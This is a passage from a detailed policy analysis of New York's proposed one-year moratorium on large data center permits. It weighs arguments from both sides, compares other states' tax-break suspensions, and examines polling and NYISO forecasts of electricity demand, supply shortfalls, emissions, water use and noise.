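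This is right as a general point about economic development, because land, public money and grid capacity that go to a data center are not available to a factory. It is much less convincing for a particular town in a particular year. A rural town with an empty industrial site and one interested developer may have no other offer. The article does not name a project that would replace the data center, and a pause does not create one. The town would need a development agency that looked for alternatives, and Garofalo argues in his April essay that such agencies are fixated on closing whatever deal they are offered.

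The reply would be stronger if it were based on price. A data center that paid ordinary taxes and the full cost of its power would have to outbid other uses of the same site and grid connection. If it did, the town would have some evidence that the data center was the best use available. The state could set up that test without stopping permits, by ending subsidies and charging data centers the full cost of their power.

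### What officials would have to do with the time

The Brookings commentary, published two weeks after Hochul's order, accepts that a moratorium can give a community time to negotiate benefits or decide whether it wants a data center at all, but argues that a moratorium is not enough. Unless officials also gather data, make projects more transparent, and bring legislators, companies and residents together, the conflict will probably continue.

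The New York bill partly does this through DEC's report and the public hearings. But Brookings also points out that estimates of the industry's effects vary widely because analysts lack access to the companies' own data, and the bill does not require operators of existing data centers to supply the figures for DEC's report. DEC can get some figures from its permit files but might have to ask operators for the rest, and Depp reports that only 28 of 377 companies answered when Texas asked about their plans. A chapter amendment that made reporting compulsory would improve the study more than several extra months would.

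### Demand that moves elsewhere

Besides arguing that rules are possible without a pause, Depp argues that stopping permits would not ease the power shortage, since it builds no generators or transmission lines, and that demand for computing will continue wherever data centers are built. He also argues that a pause would teach officials very little because it treats all projects alike. Deposits, proof that a developer controls the site, and construction deadlines would separate serious projects from speculative ones.

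His best point is about sorting projects. A speculator who only has a name on a list loses almost nothing by waiting a year, but a developer who has ordered equipment, signed up customers and hired builders can lose a great deal. A pause therefore falls hardest on the projects most likely to be real. It would also protect existing data centers from new competition in the state, which is an odd result for people who worry about the power of big technology companies.

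The claim that demand moves elsewhere weakens the case for a pause less than Depp thinks. Residents who object to noise or the loss of farmland want the project to move. Relocation would not remedy harms that cross state lines, such as greenhouse gas emissions or higher electricity prices on a grid that several states share. But New York's grid operator covers only New York, while the one that serves Pennsylvania covers thirteen states and the District of Columbia. A data center that moved from New York to Pennsylvania would probably shift most of its effect on electricity prices out of New York, along with its tax payments.

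Depp agrees with Garofalo and Adelson on more than the tone of either article suggests. He wants data centers to pay the costs they cause and disclose their material commitments early, and he would repeal any tax exemption that could not be justified under a neutral tax system. Garofalo and Adelson want much the same. Depp disagrees with them about whether permits should stop while officials put these changes in place, and about requirements such as the bill's renewable-energy quotas, which he would reject even without a pause.

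### Suspending only the tax breaks

A state can also pause its subsidies and let construction continue. Garofalo and Adelson say Ohio, Oregon and Arizona have done this, and that Oregon's measure covers only its largest data center subsidy while the other two states' measures are broader. All three did suspend a tax break, but by different means and for different periods.

| State | What the state suspended | How and for how long | What continues |
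|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | New exemptions from the state sales tax | Governor's directive, after June 1, 2026, while legislators study the industry | Exemptions already granted |
| Oregon | New property tax exemptions in standard enterprise zones | Law, from June 5, 2026 until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session | Two other tax programs, and exemptions already approved |
| Arizona | New applications for a sales and use tax exemption | Budget law, from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2029 | Exemptions for projects that qualified earlier |

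Garofalo and Adelson are wrong that the program Oregon suspended is the state's largest. State officials Albertine and Held (2026), in *Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee*, put the property taxes that data centers avoided in the current year at $39.1 million in standard enterprise zones, the suspended program, and $233.6 million in long-term rural zones, which remain open to new data centers. A third program, also open, cost $32 million on a slightly different measure. Oregon therefore suspended about an eighth of the total. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026) makes the same mistake. The suspended program is the largest only by the number of data centers that use it.

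Ohio's pause is broader but has less legal force. Governor Mike DeWine told the state's tax credit authority to stop considering new requests for the data center sales-tax exemption after Signal Ohio reported that it had cost $1.6 billion in 2025, compared with an official estimate of about $136 million. A later governor could reverse this directive. Stein (2026), in *Legislature could rein in data centers' sales-tax break by taxing their equipment*, objects that the directive leaves in place existing exemptions, which were worth about $2 billion a year including local taxes.

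Ohio is also a small test of whether a pause leads to rules, and six months was not enough for the state to settle even the question of subsidies. Two weeks after DeWine's announcement, a dispute over tax breaks between Republican leaders in the two houses stalled a wider package of data center regulations, according to Tomich's *Tax dispute derails Ohio effort to regulate data centers* (2026). In late November, a bill to end new tax exemptions had just had its first hearing and was unlikely to pass, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Ohio Bill Aims to End Data Center Tax Break* (2026).

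Arizona's pause was a compromise. Axios' *Bipartisan budget includes Trump tax cuts and data center subsidy moratorium* (2026) reports that Governor Katie Hobbs had wanted to repeal the exemption and that the state expected the three-year halt to save $57 million. The rush of applications may reduce that saving. Companies that applied by June 30 remained eligible under the old law, and exemptions usually last ten years, according to KPMG's *This Week in State Tax (TWIST)* (2026). Oregon had a similar problem because technology companies applied before the suspension began, VanderHart (2026) reports in *As Oregon cities buck data centers*.

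A pause on tax breaks costs the state less than a pause on permits if the data centers would be built without them, because the state keeps the tax revenue and still gets the construction. It would not satisfy every opponent of the New York bill, since Ohio's Chamber of Commerce and labor unions warned that even this could send investment to other states (Fortune, 2026). But a pause on tax breaks acts directly on subsidies, which the New York bill would only count. New York could suspend its tax breaks for data centers while DEC kept issuing permits, so that projects that depended on public money would have to wait and the rest could go ahead.

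Suspending expanded tax benefits for data centers, as Oregon did, would do nothing about noise, water or electricity bills. When Oregon adopted its suspension, Representative Nancy Nathanson presented it as a pause to consider the issue carefully "instead of an outright prohibition", according to the Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for data centers* (2026). The suspension did not satisfy the public for long. Sierra (2026) reported in *Kotek’s push against data centers unlikely to slow expansion in Eastern Oregon* that on September 8, three months after the suspension took effect, Governor Tina Kotek told a cheering crowd of protesters at the state capitol that she now supported a statewide moratorium on building new data centers.

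## The case against in the Post-Journal

The Post-Journal, the daily newspaper of Jamestown in far western New York, published three pieces on the pause in June and July 2026. Rolland Kidder, a local resident, attacked the bill in an opinion column. A news report explained why Assemblyman Andrew Molitor, a Republican from Westfield, voted against it. A July editorial about Hochul's order, not the bill, called a pause reasonable for the time being. Kidder and Molitor were both thinking of a closed power station in Dunkirk, a small city on Lake Erie in the same county as Jamestown.

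### Using data without hosting data centers

In The Post-Journal's *The politics of data centers*, Kidder complains that New Yorkers want "instant gratification" from their phones, computers and televisions but expect other states to supply the electricity and buildings. He admits that few people would want to live beside a data center, because it hums and uses a lot of energy. He compares the moratorium to the state's policy on natural gas, which New York burns in its power plants but, he says, does not let anyone produce.

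Kidder says gas supplies about half of New York's electricity. That is roughly right for power generated in the state since the Indian Point nuclear plant closed in 2021. Gas probably supplies a somewhat smaller share of the electricity New Yorkers use, because the state also imports power, including Canadian hydropower. Kidder overstates the state's ban, which covers hydraulic fracturing but not all gas production.

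Using a service does not normally oblige a place to host it. New Yorkers buy cars made in other states, but New York doesn't have to build a car factory. The argument is stronger if the price of the service doesn't cover its full cost. If a data center in Ohio raises its neighbors' electricity bills, those neighbors are paying part of the cost of serving its customers in New York. Charging the data center the full cost would solve that problem wherever it was built.

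Demand in New York also doesn't determine how many data centers the state should have. People anywhere in the world can use a model trained in Genesee County, so a large AI site upstate would mostly serve people who live elsewhere.

Kidder's examples are asking Siri a question, navigating a car and streaming football. The R Street Institute makes the same argument at greater length, warning that without data centers the public would have fewer choices and worse services. "Maybe we need fewer, but none?" Kidder asks. But existing data centers would keep running during the pause, and DEC could still approve new ones below 20 MW. According to City Journal, which opposes the bill, the facilities that process voice commands are generally the smaller ones. Kidder's argument would be much stronger against a permanent ban that many states copied, because then each state would be relying on others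 to host data centers.

### Whether one year could become ten

Kidder also complains that Albany puts off whatever is controversial, and that the one-year pause could easily last ten years. The first complaint is only partly fair, because the bill also decides some matters through permanent rules on rates, wages and renewable power, which he leaves out.

The ten-year figure is a guess, since the bill's pause ends on a fixed date and extending it would take another law or an order from the governor. Kidder doesn't explain how that would happen, but it is easy to imagine. Legislators could find it hard to let a popular pause expire, particularly if DEC's study was late, and in the June debate Gonzalez left open the possibility of another moratorium.

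The Post-Journal's *State's data center moratorium is reasonable* expresses a milder version of the same fear. The editors accept that the state needs time to write protections for a new industry, but they worry that over the year the state will add so many regulations, piece by piece, that the industry never arrives. They cite New York's long review of fracking, which ended in a ban. They also share the "apprehension" of the unions and business groups that objected to Hochul's order.

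That worry applies more to the order than to the bill. Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* explains that the order requires DEC to pause its review of incomplete applications while another state agency prepares a general environmental study of data centers. The bill's pause would end whether or not its study was ready. Under either one, however, the findings could lead to rules strict enough to keep developers away even after the pause ends.

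The Post-Journal also argues that Hochul did nothing different "legally" from the towns and villages that have paused wind farms, solar projects and battery storage. The comparison is fair as to purpose, and it makes it hard to support those local pauses while calling a pause on data centers wrong in principle. But it is too simple as a legal claim, because a town board votes on a pause for its own land, while Hochul acted alone and her order binds towns that would welcome a data center.

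### The Dunkirk power plant

Dunkirk might be one of those towns. Its coal-fired plant opened in the 1950s and closed in January 2016, and the city lost an estimated 40 percent of its tax base and 150 jobs, according to BTPM's *Shuttered NRG Dunkirk power plant gets new owner* (2026). The owner, NRG Energy, has transferred the site to Genover, a Texas firm that redevelops old industrial property. The Post-Journal's *Options remain for former NRG plant* (2026) reports that Mark Geise, who runs the county's industrial development agency, told his board that Genover usually demolishes such plants, cleans up the land and prepares it for a data center, new power generation or other industry. He also mentioned nuclear power as a possibility.

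The idea of a data center there is several years old. The city and county commissioned the *NRG Power Plant Feasibility Study and Alternatives Analysis* after NRG gave up on restarting the plant. The Post-Journal (2026) reports that two of the preferred concepts in the 2021 study included a data center, and that the other proposals were power generation, industrial development and battery storage.

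On the Assembly floor, Molitor asked whether the bill made an exception for brownfields, or former industrial land that may be contaminated. The bill printed by the New York State Senate has no such exception. Its only provision on previously developed sites requires DEC to report on whether data centers are reusing them. That clause refers to "publicly-owned lands", so DEC could read it as excluding a private site like Dunkirk's.

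The pause probably wouldn't delay a data center in Dunkirk by much, however. In June, planning documents still listed a data center as one possible use of the site, and Genover had yet to plan and prepare it. Genover could do much of that work during a year without DEC permits. The former coal plant on Cayuga Lake is a better example of what Molitor fears, because a developer already wants to turn it into a 138 MW campus that could grow to 400 MW, according to Bisnow.

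Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed that state's moratorium over a similar problem. The Rockefeller Institute reports that she supported a temporary pause and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a development already under way at a former paper mill in Jay. Hochul could ask for a comparable exemption in a chapter amendment. An exemption for one advanced project would be easy to write, but one for every old industrial site would allow some of the largest proposals, because developers value former power plants for their grid connections.

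Kidder suggests pairing a data center in Dunkirk with gas-fired generation that would also back up the grid. The owners of Pennsylvania's Homer City coal plant, once the state's largest, have a similar plan. They intend to build a $10 billion data center campus with seven gas turbines, according to ABC News' *Pennsylvania's largest coal-fired power plant, now retired, to become gas-powered data center*.

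In New York, the one-year pause would be a smaller obstacle to such a plan than the bill's renewable-energy quotas. A data center in Dunkirk could meet the quotas by contracting for renewable power if the gas plant sold its output to the grid, but it could hardly do so if it ran mainly on its own turbines. City Journal adds that state regulators have blocked new gas plants since 2021, so the gas plant would face trouble even if Hochul vetoed the bill.

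It is also unclear whether Dunkirk wants a data center. Kidder writes that he is sure its residents would support one but offers no evidence. The newspaper's report on Molitor mentions vocal opposition to a possible data center in the nearby town of Portland. Molitor himself made a different request in February, when he stood near the plant with State Senator George Borrello and Congressman Nick Langworthy and asked Hochul to have it generate electricity again, according to the New York State Senate's *Borrello, Langworthy and Molitor Call on Governor Hochul to Repower NRG Plant* (2026).

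### Empire AI and the research exemption

Molitor's harshest charge in The Post-Journal's *Molitor: State data center delay is hypocritical* is that the state would stop private companies from building data centers while it kept building its own. He was referring to Empire AI, a $500 million public-private consortium that New York launched to provide computing power for AI research, with a supercomputing center at the State University at Buffalo.

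City Journal makes the same complaint but puts the project at 15 MW, which weakens the argument. The pause applies only to data centers of 20 MW or more, so it would not cover a 15 MW project even if the bill had no exemption for research. A private company could also get permits for a data center of that size during the pause.

The exemption does matter for the permanent rules on efficiency, renewable power and construction, which would apply to a 15 MW private data center but not to a public research center of the same size. Supporters could reply that the research center serves the public and makes no profit, but that is a better reason to help pay for its renewable power than to excuse it from buying any. Molitor is right that the state would hold companies to a standard it does not set for itself.

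The exemption also has no upper limit. DEC could approve a state university's 100 MW research center during the pause while refusing a company's identical building next door. But the exemption is narrower than Molitor implied. It applies only where a public research institution controls the facility, and Empire AI has private members, so the project is not automatically exempt. The university's role makes an exemption likely, but the bill does not name Empire AI.

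### What towns can refuse and what they cannot approve

Molitor also told the Assembly that the bill "takes away that local control", a complaint that Genesee County's development agency shares. He would leave the decision to local governments and the state's environmental review law.

Towns would keep all their current powers to refuse a data center. They can decline to rezone farmland, reject a site plan or adopt their own moratorium, as Oneonta did in May. Communities in the Finger Lakes were still weighing local restrictions in November, according to *New York's data center fight reflects growing concerns over power, costs* (2026), an article on the news site FingerLakes1.com. But a town's approval has never been enough for a large data center that also needs DEC permits. During the pause, a town could approve such a project and still not get it for a year. Molitor's objection is therefore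 about the freedom to accept a data center, which matters a good deal to a city that has lost 40 percent of its tax base.

Supporters reply that a town's decision affects people who have no vote in it. The AI Now Institute argues that when a data center connects to the grid in one city, electricity bills can rise for every customer in the utility's service area. The host town collects property taxes or negotiated payments, while neighboring towns share the higher bills and receive none of that revenue. A town board could therefore act in its own residents' interest by approving a project that leaves the region worse off.

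This is a good argument for state rules on electricity rates but a weaker one for stopping permits, because the neighbors' main financial objection disappears once a data center pays the whole cost of its power. Noise and lost farmland are mostly local matters, and the host town has a better claim than the state to decide them.

Apart from its rules on rates, the bill does little for neighboring towns. Only the host community is entitled to a hearing and a program of benefits, so residents just over the town line, who might hear the data center's fans at night, would have no right to a hearing in their own town.

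Molitor weakened his own case when he called the bill an admission that the state's grid is in a "seriously bad place". If the grid is short of capacity, each town that approves a data center leaves less for everyone else, and town boards have little reason to consider that. His remedy, more generation and better transmission lines, would deal with the shortage directly but take far longer than a year.

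### Election politics

City Journal accuses Albany's politicians of needing an "energy boogeyman" to blame for rising electricity rates. The Legislature passed the bill five months before an election for governor and all 213 legislative seats. Bloomberg Government reported that Democrats acknowledged the need to address voters' concerns about data centers before November. Gonzalez denied that the election was the sole motive, calling the issue "bigger than any one election cycle".

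Her denial does not rule out the election as one motive among several, but her conduct supports what she did deny. She co-sponsored the much harsher bill in February, and she spoke at a rally for this one on December 2, a month after the election, as Dalban reports.

The pause was popular. On June 17–23, the Siena Research Institute (2026) asked 1,120 registered voters whether each of several measures passed by the Legislature would be good or bad for New York, including "a one-year moratorium on new permits for large data centers" (margin of error 3.6 percentage points). On August 3–6, after Hochul's order, it asked 691 likely voters whether the moratorium was the right or wrong decision for the state (Siena Research Institute, 2026; margin of error 4.6 points).

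| Group | June: good / bad for New York | August: right / wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 46% / 21% | 52% / 25% |
| Democrats | 53% / 16% | 61% / 23% |
| Republicans | 40% / 27% | 40% / 27% |
| Independents and others | 40% / 24% | 51% / 24% |
| Upstate | 45% / 24% | 54% / 20% |
| Union households | 58% / 20% | 54% / 23% |

The rise from 46 to 52 percent is hard to interpret because the two polls asked different questions of different kinds of voters, and Hochul had "heavily promoted" her order in between (City & State, 2026). In June a third of respondents were in the middle or had no opinion, and Don Levy, Siena's director, told Newsday that these people "could be wooed". By August that group was down to 23 percent. Neither question mentioned jobs, tax revenue or electricity bills, so the answers do not show how many people would support a pause if their own town lost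 a project because of it.

Some support for the moratorium may reflect feelings about AI more than about data centers. In the Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll Of Likely New York State Voters* (2026), 29 percent viewed AI favorably in August and 52 percent unfavorably.

The Empire Center, a free-market think tank in Albany, polled 600 likely voters on July 6–8 and got what looks like a different result. In its *Opinion Poll 2026* (2026), 43 percent would require data centers to build their own power sources, and another 16 percent would allow partial use of the grid if data centers invested in local upgrades. One-third would not allow data centers under any circumstances. The think tank concludes that New Yorkers prefer conditions to an outright ban. But it did not ask about a temporary pause, and a voter who wants conditions could easily support a pause while the state writes them.

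The Legislature was more divided by party than the public was. Siena's pollster, Steven Greenberg, said in WSHU's *New statewide poll shows voters put affordability, data center moratorium at top* (2026) that he did not see "the typical partisan divide" on the issue. In both polls, more Republicans supported the pause than opposed it, though each poll included only a couple of hundred Republicans, so these figures are rough. But most Republican legislators, including Molitor and Borrello, opposed the bill. The desire to win votes could explain why Democrats passed it, but not the Republican opposition.

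There is less evidence that the pause decided anyone's vote. Siena did not ask voters how important the moratorium was to them, although WSHU's headline places it at the top of their priorities. In the Siena Research Institute's *Hochul Favorability & Approval Ratings Edge Up* (2026), 53 percent of respondents chose the cost of living as the most important issue facing the state, from a list that did not include data centers. Some of them may have been thinking of electricity bills they blame on data centers, but the poll doesn't distinguish them from people worried about rent or groceries.

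Hochul's lead over her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, did not visibly grow after the order. She led by 20 points among registered voters in June and by 10 among likely voters in August, though the drop partly reflects the different samples. In September she led by 9 points, 50 to 41 percent (Chojnacki, 2026, *New Yorkers sound off on Gov race, data centers*). She won on November 3, and the Associated Press called the race as soon as the polls closed (Lewis, 2026, *Hochul cruises to reelection*).

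Viera (2026), in *Data centers became decisive issue for NYS voters*, connects that victory to the moratorium. A week later, the same news site, FingerLakes1.com, reported in *Data center backlash becomes part of New York's post-election debate* (2026) that analysts disagreed about how much data centers had affected the results. Hochul already had a large lead before the order and might well have won without it.

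A pause passed to win votes could still be good policy, since legislators are supposed to care what voters want. But an electoral motive would give some support to Kidder's fear of a ten-year moratorium. If the pause is still popular when it is about to expire, legislators will have a reason to extend it even if the state has finished its study and its rules.

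## Forecasts of electricity demand, emissions, water use and noise

Supporters of the bill take their main electricity figures from NYISO's interconnection queue. Gonzalez's June release on the New York State Senate site cites 28 data centers requesting 9,682 MW. Kelles later wrote of "over 12 gigawatts worth of data center proposals" in her newsletter on the New York State Assembly site, but that figure appears to be the total for large customers of every kind. NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* lists 51 large projects in the queue requesting 12,670 MW as of May 1, including chip factories, hydrogen plants and other manufacturers. If Gonzalez's count dates from about the same time, data centers account for roughly three-quarters of the power requested.

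### How a project enters the queue

According to the *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) by NYISO's market monitoring unit, a new customer must apply to NYISO if it wants more than 10 MW from the high-voltage grid or more than 80 MW from a utility's local lines. The bill uses different thresholds, so a 60 MW data center on local lines would be subject to the pause but might never appear in NYISO's queue.

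NYISO then studies whether the project would endanger the high-voltage grid. Once a NYISO committee approves the study, the developer negotiates a connection agreement with the local utility, and NYISO is not a party to it. The study does not require anyone to build upgrades. It also does not assess whether the state would have enough power plants if all the other projects in the queue went ahead too.

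A project that enters the queue may never be built. Of the 51 projects, 33 had not finished the NYISO study on May 1, and only one was under construction. Projects drop out because they fail to get permits or financing, or because the business case changes. Developers also hedge by requesting a connection for the same project in several places. The Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO’s Power Trends Report* (2026) calls the resulting duplicates "ghost load". If two of those places are in New York, the state's queue counts the project twice.

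The record so far gives little reason to expect that all of the proposed load will materialize. The NYISO MMU found that about 500 MW of large projects, mostly cryptocurrency mines, had started operating in New York in the past decade. Developers applied for more than 8,000 MW in 2025 alone. But the AI boom is new, so the past decade may be a poor guide to how many of these projects will succeed.

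### From requests to a forecast

NYISO staff judge case by case which projects in the queue are mature enough to include in a forecast, how quickly their demand will grow and whether they would cut their use when the grid is short of power. The main forecast includes the projects they expect, along with some that are not in the queue, according to NYISO's *2026 Gold Book Forecast Graphs* (2026). A lower forecast assumes less growth from large customers, and a higher one adds projects that the main forecast leaves out.

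On this basis, NYISO expects as much as 2,880 MW of the queue's demand to be on the grid by 2040, or about 23 percent of the total. In July 2025 the queue was 6,055 MW, and NYISO expected 2,500 to 4,000 MW of it by 2035. The queue more than doubled in ten months, but NYISO did not raise its estimate of what developers would build, although the two estimates cover different years.

Other forecasters might expect more demand than NYISO does. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (2026) assumes that 95 percent of data centers under construction and 50 percent of planned ones will be completed. Half of New York's queue would be about 6,300 MW, more than twice NYISO's figure. However, the laboratory's "planned" projects may be further along than a typical request in New York, and its 50 percent completion rate is also an assumption.

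Other parts of the country have this problem too. According to the *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025), by the consulting firm Grid Strategies, utilities and grid operators forecast in 2022 that US peak demand would grow by 24 GW over five years. In 2025 they forecast five-year growth of 166 GW, about 55 percent of it from data centers. Grid Strategies thinks utilities need to better account for the chance that a project is never finished.

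The effect on New York's peak demand depends heavily on that chance. The table's estimates are high because they are based on every completed project drawing all the power it requested at peak demand. The last column compares the result with the 2025 peak of 31,405 MW.

| Share of the queue built | All 51 large projects | The 28 data centers | All projects, compared with the 2025 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
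| 10% | 1,267 MW | 968 MW | 4% |
| 30% | 3,801 MW | 2,905 MW | 12% |
| 100% | 12,670 MW | 9,682 MW | 40% |

If 10 percent of the requested load in NYISO's queue is built, planners could manage the increase in demand. If all of it is built, New York would need roughly a third more power plants than it has now. NYISO does not expect that, and supporters of the bill who cite the full queue should say that it is a list of requests.

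In its main forecast, NYISO still expects large customers to drive most of the near-term growth in demand, and electric heating and cars to matter more later. On NYISO's previous figures, large customers' electricity use would rise from 3.7 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025 to 15.1 TWh in 2030 and level off at 19.3 TWh by the mid-2030s, according to the analysts Modo Energy (2026). The increase to 2030 equals about 7.5 percent of the state's total electricity use in 2025. NYISO's forecast graphs group data centers with factories, so they do not show data centers' share of the growth.

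### Whether the queue equals twice the use of every household

Kelles wrote that 12 GW is almost double the energy that all households in the state consume. Food & Water Watch (2026) and its allies made a similar claim in a letter to Hochul on July 13, the day before her order. The comparison mixes power with energy. The queue lists the most power a project could draw at one moment, while household consumption is the energy used over a month or a year. Comparing them requires an assumption about how many hours the projects would run.

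New York has about 7.8 million households, by NYISO's count. At 600 kilowatt-hours a month each, which is close to the state average, they use about 56 TWh a year. The whole queue would use 111 TWh if it ran at full power every hour of the year. The claim's arithmetic is therefore correct, but it assumes that developers build every project and run it at full power all year, and it counts the factories in the queue as data centers. The 28 data centers alone would use about one and a half times as much as the households. The 2,880 MW that NYISO expects would use less than half as much as the households.

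The comparison also changes at peak demand, when the grid is most likely to run short. Statewide demand at the 2025 peak was about 1.8 times the year's average. If household demand rises by the same ratio, it would reach nearly 12 GW at the peak, and the whole queue would roughly equal it instead of being twice as large.

### How little spare capacity the state has

The best evidence for supporters' worries about the grid is that it has little spare capacity even for the expected growth. The Regional Plan Association notes that NYISO's margin for normal summer conditions fell from 2,227 MW in 2019 to 417 MW in 2026. The proposed data center at Massena, near the Canadian border, would draw 635 MW by itself.

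In November NYISO projected a statewide power shortage of 225 MW in 2033 and about 1,850 MW by 2036, according to the Post-Journal's *ISO projects statewide power shortfall for first time* (2026) and Walton's *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* (2026). New York City and the Lower Hudson Valley would run short a year earlier, in 2032, according to Headwaters Wire's *New York grid operator identifies statewide supply shortfall beginning in 2033* (2026). Transmission lines within the state would not be enough to close the statewide gap.

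Planners want the grid to run short of supply no more than about one day in ten years. The 1,850 MW shortage is the extra capacity the state would need to meet that standard, assuming that capacity never broke down, and is not a forecast of blackouts.

Unlike air conditioners, which add to demand only in summer, data centers draw nearly as much power in January as in July. This makes the problem worse because gas plants may struggle to get fuel in severe cold, when heating customers come first. In *2027-2028 IRM PBC*, a NYISO presentation on the state's reserve requirement, Sealander (2026) compared two successive forecasts. The newer one raised the summer peak by 376 MW, to 32,024 MW, and the winter peak by 732 MW, to 25,254 MW. The power plant capacity the state needed rose by 554 MW, more than the increase in the summer peak, whereas in earlier years it had typically risen by less than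 that peak did.

These projections can change quickly. A draft of NYISO's 2024 assessment raised concern about a shortage in 2034, but the final version did not, because NYISO had concluded that some large customers would reduce their use when supplies were tight, RTO Insider reported. No new power plant contributed to the improvement. The 2026 projection could change by just as much in either direction.

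### What a one-year pause would do about the shortage

The 2026 assessment uses the main load forecast (NYISO, 2026), so the projected 1,850 MW shortage already accounts for demand from the large projects that NYISO expects. Without any of those projects, much of the shortage might disappear. But some of that demand comes from factories, which the bill would not pause, and the bill would only delay data centers.

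A one-year delay would do very little to reduce the forecast electricity shortage. If Hochul signed the bill in December 2026, the pause would end about five years before the first statewide shortage. In the forecast that Modo Energy describes, demand from large customers levels off by the mid-2030s, so nearly all the delayed data centers would be running by 2036. The pause would reduce the shortage only if the state used the year to change what gets built, for example by requiring data centers to bring their own power supply or use less electricity at peak times.

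The moratorium would do little about the state's earliest expected power shortages. NYISO has warned that New York City could fall short of its reliability standards from summer 2026 and Long Island from summer 2027, mainly because old power plants are closing and both areas lack transmission to bring in power. The largest data center proposals are upstate.

The NYISO MMU gives supporters of the moratorium a better argument than the size of the queue does. A data center can be built faster than the power plants needed to supply it, and high electricity prices might not deter its owner. Yet there is no formal process for warning state and local officials when new demand would make the grid unreliable, and NYISO's own role is mostly to supply information. A town board could therefore approve a data center without learning that the region had no power to spare.

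The MMU recommends that NYISO publish how much inflexible demand each part of the grid can take, so that utilities and the state can limit connections where the grid can't supply them. It does not conclude that permits should stop everywhere. Under its proposal, customers who agree to cut their use at peak times would get faster and cheaper connections, and would need a new study if they later wanted uninterrupted power. The PSC has opened a proceeding on how the state handles large connections.

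### Whether the real shortage is of supply

Opponents reply that data centers would not be a problem if New York had built enough power plants. City Journal's *New York’s Data Center Moratorium is a Huge Mistake* blames "New York's unwillingness to expand supply" and says the moratorium distracts from it.

NYISO's figures support much of this. Since 2019, 4.4 GW of generating capacity has shut down or stopped supplying the market, while new plants and upgrades have added only 2.9 GW. Some of the plants closed after a 2019 state rule set strict pollution limits for old plants that run at peak times. NYISO also says that state policy has in some cases discouraged investment in plants that can run on demand.

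The state is only one of the causes, however. Since 2019, 106 supply projects totaling 14,285 MW have completed NYISO's connection process, but only 14 of them, totaling 4,561 MW, are under construction. NYISO attributes the delays to financing, equipment shortages and rising costs as well as permits. The Post-Journal's *ISO calls for new generation, transmission upgrades* (2026) mentions that the federal government has held up offshore wind farms. According to the Regional Plan Association, a turbine for a large gas plant now takes at least five years to arrive and costs nearly 200 percent more than in 2019.

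The wait for gas turbines weakens City Journal's case. Even if Albany approved every proposed gas plant tomorrow, new turbines would arrive in the early 2030s, and a data center built in two or three years would compete for existing supply until then. Two offshore wind farms totaling 1.7 GW are due sooner, by 2027, and a new line from Quebec began delivering power to New York City in May. But wind is intermittent, and the line's owner isn't obliged to deliver in winter.

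Opponents of the moratorium are largely right about how the shortage arose, but they are less convincing when they disclaim responsibility for demand. The state can influence demand within a year or two, while most new supply takes longer. The sensible way to influence demand is to attach conditions to new connections.

### Emissions from power plants and backup generators

Between 1999 and 2025, New York power plants' emissions per unit of electricity fell by 38 percent for carbon dioxide and 89 percent for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, according to NYISO. Data centers' effect on emissions is harder to determine because it depends on which plants run more to supply them.

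Upstate New York's dams and reactors already sell nearly everything they can produce. When a new data center takes some of that power, another plant has to replace it for everyone else, and in New York that is usually a gas plant. Gas plants also ran more after the Indian Point nuclear plant closed in 2021, and carbon emissions rose. Developers prefer to cite the average mix of generation upstate, where 87 percent of electricity in 2025 came from sources without emissions, mainly nuclear and hydropower. The company behind a proposed 200 MW data center in Ilion, in the Mohawk Valley, promises a "fossil-fuel free project" that uses the region's clean energy, the Rockefeller Institute (2026) reports.

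A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A data center drawing a steady 100 MW, supplied entirely by such plants, would cause about 350,000 tons of emissions a year. The 2,880 MW that NYISO expects from all large customers would cause up to 10 million tons a year. These are rough upper figures for modern plants, and emissions would be far lower if the customers paid for new wind, solar or nuclear plants that nobody would have built otherwise. Emissions would be higher if old plants supplied the power.

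Old power plants affect local air quality the most. During a three-day heat wave in June 2025, old gas turbines produced about 2.5 percent of the electricity from New York City's power plants but 28 percent of those plants' nitrogen oxide emissions. Extra demand on the hottest days could keep turbines like these running longer.

Data centers also pollute directly when they run their backup generators. The Massena project would have 316 diesel generators. They would normally run only for tests and power cuts, so their yearly emissions could be small even if neighbors breathed a lot of exhaust on a few days. Flexible electricity use could make this worse, because a data center that switches from the grid to diesel during a heat wave leaves more electricity for everyone else but pollutes the air nearby. A state rule that rewards flexible customers would have to distinguish between those that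 reduce their computing and those that run generators.

### Water use and noise

Gonzalez's office says data centers use "billions of gallons of water a year" but gives no source and no figure for New York. Food & Water Watch warns of "enormous water withdrawals" and "dangerous noise levels" but gives no figures for either.

A data center's water use can be roughly estimated from its electricity use, because nearly all that electricity turns into heat. Evaporating about 390 gallons of water removes one megawatt-hour of heat. A 100 MW data center that relied entirely on evaporation would therefore lose about 940,000 gallons a day, or 340 million a year. Nine such sites would use about three billion gallons a year, so the claim about billions is plausible for a whole country with many large sites. But a data center of the same size that used fans to cool water in sealed pipes would lose almost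 none.

A data center designed to save water usually needs more electricity, particularly on hot days when the grid is under most strain. The sensible choice depends on the location, since a site beside one of the Great Lakes has less reason to save water than one that shares a small town's wells. A water permit sets only the maximum a company may take. The permit for a million gallons a day from Cayuga Lake, for example, does not show how much the company will pump or how much it will return to the lake.

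Noise is even more local. The steady hum comes mainly from cooling fans, and the generators add to it during tests. Because decibels are logarithmic, 316 identical generators running together at one spot would be about 25 decibels louder than one, which most people would hear as five or six times as loud. In open air, sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Walls, hills and wind change this a lot, and a low hum carries farther than a high-pitched whine. Residents of Massena may be right to worry, but they can't work out from the number of generators how much noise would reach their homes.

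### What companies know and DEC would have to find out

Estimates vary so widely partly because outsiders have to guess how a data center will operate. The National Laboratory of the Rockies assumes that servers draw between 40 and 90 percent of their rated power on average, and that cooling and other equipment raise a building's total use to between 1.1 and 1.8 times what the servers draw. For 100 MW of servers, these ranges give an average total of 44 to 162 MW, and the most likely values give 91 MW. An operator could quickly narrow this range by releasing its own figures, but they might show competitors how much computing it does and how efficiently.

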